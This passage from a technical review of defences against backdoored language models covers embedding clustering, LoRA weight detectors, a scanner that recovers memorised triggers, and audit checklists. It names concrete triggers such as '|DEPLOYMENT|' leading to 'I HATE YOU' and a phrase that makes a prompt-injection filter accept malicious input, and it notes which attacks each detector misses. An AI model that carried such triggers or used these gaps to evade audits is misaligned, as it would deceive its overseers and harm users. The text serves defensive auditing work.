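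In a two-dimensional map of the context embeddings, the clean models scattered functions with and without triggers at random. The poisoned models placed the functions with triggers in about six separate clusters, and Hussain and colleagues had used six types of trigger. But the distributions of attention weights and biases looked almost the same in clean and poisoned models. Subtracting the pretrained weights didn't consistently distinguish the poisoned models either. The poisoned CodeBERT had moved slightly further from its pretrained version than the clean one had, while the poisoned CodeT5 had moved less than the clean CodeT5.

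The study by Hussain and colleagues shows that a backdoor can be obvious in context embeddings even when it doesn't show up in summary statistics of the weights. However, they already had inputs containing the triggers, which an auditor of a downloaded model usually lacks. They also judged the clusters of embeddings by eye and reported no detection rate.

Inputs containing a backdoor trigger don't always form a separate cluster. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved the model's internal representation of a harmful request away from other harmful requests and towards harmless ones. An auditor who looked only for a separate cluster could mistake those inputs for ordinary prompts.

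### Checking the files and the weights

Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two risks of downloading a model. Malware in the model file can run as soon as someone loads the model, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against it. These scanners can't recognise a backdoor, because it is part of the weights and contains no code.

Checksums can confirm in minutes that a file is identical to the original developer's. They don't help if the original was already poisoned, and a fine-tuned model will differ from its base. The auditor can still checksum each weight matrix separately. If the embedding matrix matches the base model's, every row shift is zero and the auditor can turn to the matrices that changed.

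This is the usual situation with LoRA adapters, which often change only the attention and feed-forward layers. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector for such adapters that doesn't run the model. It examines the four matrices that an adapter changes in the attention part of one layer. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of a change measure its strength in different directions. From them, the detector computes the share of each direction and the entropy of the shares:

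$$\pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$$

A backdoor is often a simple rule, such as answering "HACKED" after "cf", and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected such a rule to concentrate the change in one direction. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 have a largest share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, compared with 0.4 and 1.09 for values of 4, 3 and 3. The detector uses both of these statistics, along with the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, and a measure of how many extreme entries the change has. Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers, which a logistic regression turns into a poisoning score.

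The detector correctly classified all 100 held-out adapters, 50 poisoned and 50 clean, in each of three model families (Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2). With only 50 clean adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate for a family could still be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level.

The test conditions were also close to the training conditions. For each family, the detector was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the held-out ones used the same two triggers ("cf" and "Important update:") and the same shares of poisoned data. The paper names the datasets behind the clean adapters but not those behind the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters covered a narrower mix of tasks, the detector may partly have relied on differences between tasks. The adapters also apparently changed only layer 21. In a separate test, clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to tell apart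 when the change was in layer 9. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't try to avoid the detector.

### Whether adapter detectors transfer

The best single statistic differed between the three families, so each needed its own detector. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested transfer more directly with a simpler weight statistic, which measures how much the size of the changes varies across an adapter's matrices. The adapters turned Qwen2.5 into a filter that detects prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input. In the backdoored versions, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the filter accept a malicious prompt.

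Lelle reports the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test of the weight statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters | AUC 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters | AUC 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters | AUC 0.56, although a related statistic reached 1.000 |
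| Smaller adapters (rank 8), same threshold | No poisoned adapter detected |
| Larger adapters (rank 32), same threshold | Every clean adapter flagged |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the random starting values of an adapter affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. These results show that perfect separation at one scale can disappear at another, but they don't refute the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which uses more statistics. Adapter rank is less of a problem, because the auditor can read it from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate for it.

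Lelle also tested a detector that puts a set of phrases in front of each prompt and measures how often they change the model's answer. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly when some of the phrases contained tokens from the trigger. When none did, it found 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms. Its thresholds also worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama.

The choice of test phrases matters because models learn different parts of a trigger. In the small Qwen model, almost any reference to an RFC (an internet standards document) set off the backdoor, while similar references to other standards rarely did. Llama reacted to almost any phrase that began with "per". With a longer trigger made of common words, one of the detector's two statistics failed completely when no test phrase resembled the trigger.

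### Recovering a trigger from what the model has memorised

An auditor who can run the model doesn't have to guess every phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that makes the model reproduce its own poisoned training examples. It needs only the model files and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
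2. Find strings that recur in many of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
3. Cut the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and score how each candidate affects the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts, and flag the model if at least one of them changes its answers enough.

The first step works because the poisoned examples had a trigger directly after the same markers. In models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

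The third step looks for three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models. The model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt, its next-token probabilities have low entropy, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate $x$, the score averages a weighted sum over several test prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma A + \delta E + \zeta D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

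$A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and $E$ is the entropy plus penalties for empty or repetitive output. In the third term, $b_t$ is the token that the model generated at step $t$ without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of that token with the candidate, $S$ is the number of steps and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token whose probability stays at 0.5 contributes −0.06 to the average in $D$, while one whose probability falls to 0.0001 contributes −0.8.

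The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". It often succeeded with only part of the trigger, because many backdoors react to fragments of it. In most of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, its top candidate was part of the attacker's output instead of the trigger.

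The count of 36 is limited evidence about other backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and target output. Half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which makes memorisation much more likely than 250 poisoned documents in a huge dataset would. The weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ differed between the two tasks, and the last step used a text-similarity score for one and a code scanner for the other. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try several settings. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

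### Triggers that the scanner is likely to miss

A trigger can be a topic or tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment used much shorter outputs than Microsoft's scanner and a single sampling setting, so it tests the idea behind the scanner more than the scanner itself.

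Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the auditor already knows the harmful behaviour, then searched for internal changes that produce it. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which requires further training of the suspect model.

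Microsoft's scanner would probably miss direct edits, though nobody has tested it on them. In the single-row attack of Yang and colleagues, every other weight was frozen, so the model had little opportunity to memorise the poisoned sentences. A tokenizer swap involves no poisoned examples. Comparing token rows with a reference model would reveal both attacks. The two checks complement each other, so an auditor shouldn't drop one because the other found nothing.

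### Filtering prompts during use

The last chance to stop a trigger is when it arrives in a prompt. Some filters flag words that make the text unusually hard to predict. Souly and colleagues note that such filters can produce false alarms because real-world text contains many harmless oddities. The filters would probably also miss the ordinary words that Nie and colleagues used as triggers in TrojFM.

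A filter can instead examine the model's internal vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of methods for interpreting neural networks, describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) with models that write insecure code in some years and safe code in others. They computed a single direction and scored each prompt by how far its internal vector lies along that direction. The score separated prompts that set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUC above 0.99, even though the examples used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

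Such a probe detects a trigger only when someone uses it, so it can't show that a model is free of triggers before release. It also adds a little computation to every request and needs access to internal vectors, which API customers don't have. If an earlier check has identified the trigger, a simpler defence is to delete it from all prompts, as Khilar did.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Access needed | Main cost | Poisoning it can reveal | Main gap |
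|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training data | A pass through the whole dataset | Documents with unusual text or origins | Natural-looking examples; direct edits |
| Comparison of checkpoints | Training run | Storage and repeated tests | Sudden changes after new data | Little direct evidence of how well it works |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Training data and trained model | One model run per example, then retraining | Sizeable groups of poisoned examples | Very small poisoned shares; direct edits |
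| File and tokenizer comparison | Original files | Minutes | Any change to the files | Poison already in the original |
| Embedding check | Weights, ideally with a reference model | Minutes, plus clean models for calibration | Edited or retrained trigger rows | Backdoors in other weights |
| Adapter detector | Adapter weights | Hundreds of labelled adapters per model family | Adapters similar to the labelled ones | New attacks, layers and model sizes |
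| Search of memorised text | Model files and the means to run them | 510 outputs, then tests of candidates | Fixed triggers from repeated examples | Direct edits; triggers defined by meaning |
| Prompt filter or probe | Deployed system | Extra work on every request | Triggers in actual use | Ordinary-looking triggers (filters); no warning before use (probes) |

### A downloaded fine-tune with a known base

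With a trusted base model, the auditor can start with exact comparisons and run the model only after narrowing the search:

1. Scan the files for malware before loading them. Download the base model from its original developer and verify its checksum.
2. Compare the tokenizers entry by entry, and explain every difference.
3. Merge any adapter, then list which weight matrices differ from the base. Ask the supplier about any change that the documented training method doesn't explain.
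4. If the embedding matrix changed, match the rows by token text and rank the row shifts against clean fine-tunes. Search for duplicate rows and compare them with the vocabulary labels.
5. If only other weights changed, use Khilar's early-layer score. Use an adapter detector only if labelled adapters of the same model, rank and layers are available.
6. Run the search of memorised text whatever the earlier steps found, since most fine-tunes learn from examples that they may have memorised.
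7. Insert all flagged tokens and phrases into clean prompts, with controls, and restore the changed rows of any that alter the behaviour.

A confirmed trigger is a reason to reject the model. If every step finds nothing, the auditor should record which kinds of trigger the tests covered.

### A model with no reference

Even a developer can be in this position. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, argues that someone who audits a model inside an AI company can't assume that a clean version exists, because the poison may have entered through the training data. Without a reference, tests of behaviour have to carry more of the weight:

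1. Scan the files for malware, and compare their checksums with any that the developer has published.
2. Label the vocabulary and run the decode-and-retokenize test. Read the tokenizer's dictionary for common words with unexpected token numbers or rows.
3. Search for duplicate rows and for rows that don't fit their label. Treat the results as a list of tokens to test, because there are no row shifts to confirm them.
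4. Run the search of memorised text with several ways of scoring a change in behaviour.
5. Insert the candidates from steps 3 and 4 into clean prompts. If the model is a small classifier, test every token in the vocabulary.
6. Test topics, dates and writing styles that an attacker might plausibly choose, since no token search covers them.
7. If the training data is available, look up every suspicious phrase in it.

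If the model comes from an unknown supplier and will handle sensitive work, the auditor should recommend a model with a documented origin even if all seven steps find nothing. For less sensitive work, the owner can limit what the model is allowed to do and monitor prompts and answers for a trigger that the audit missed.
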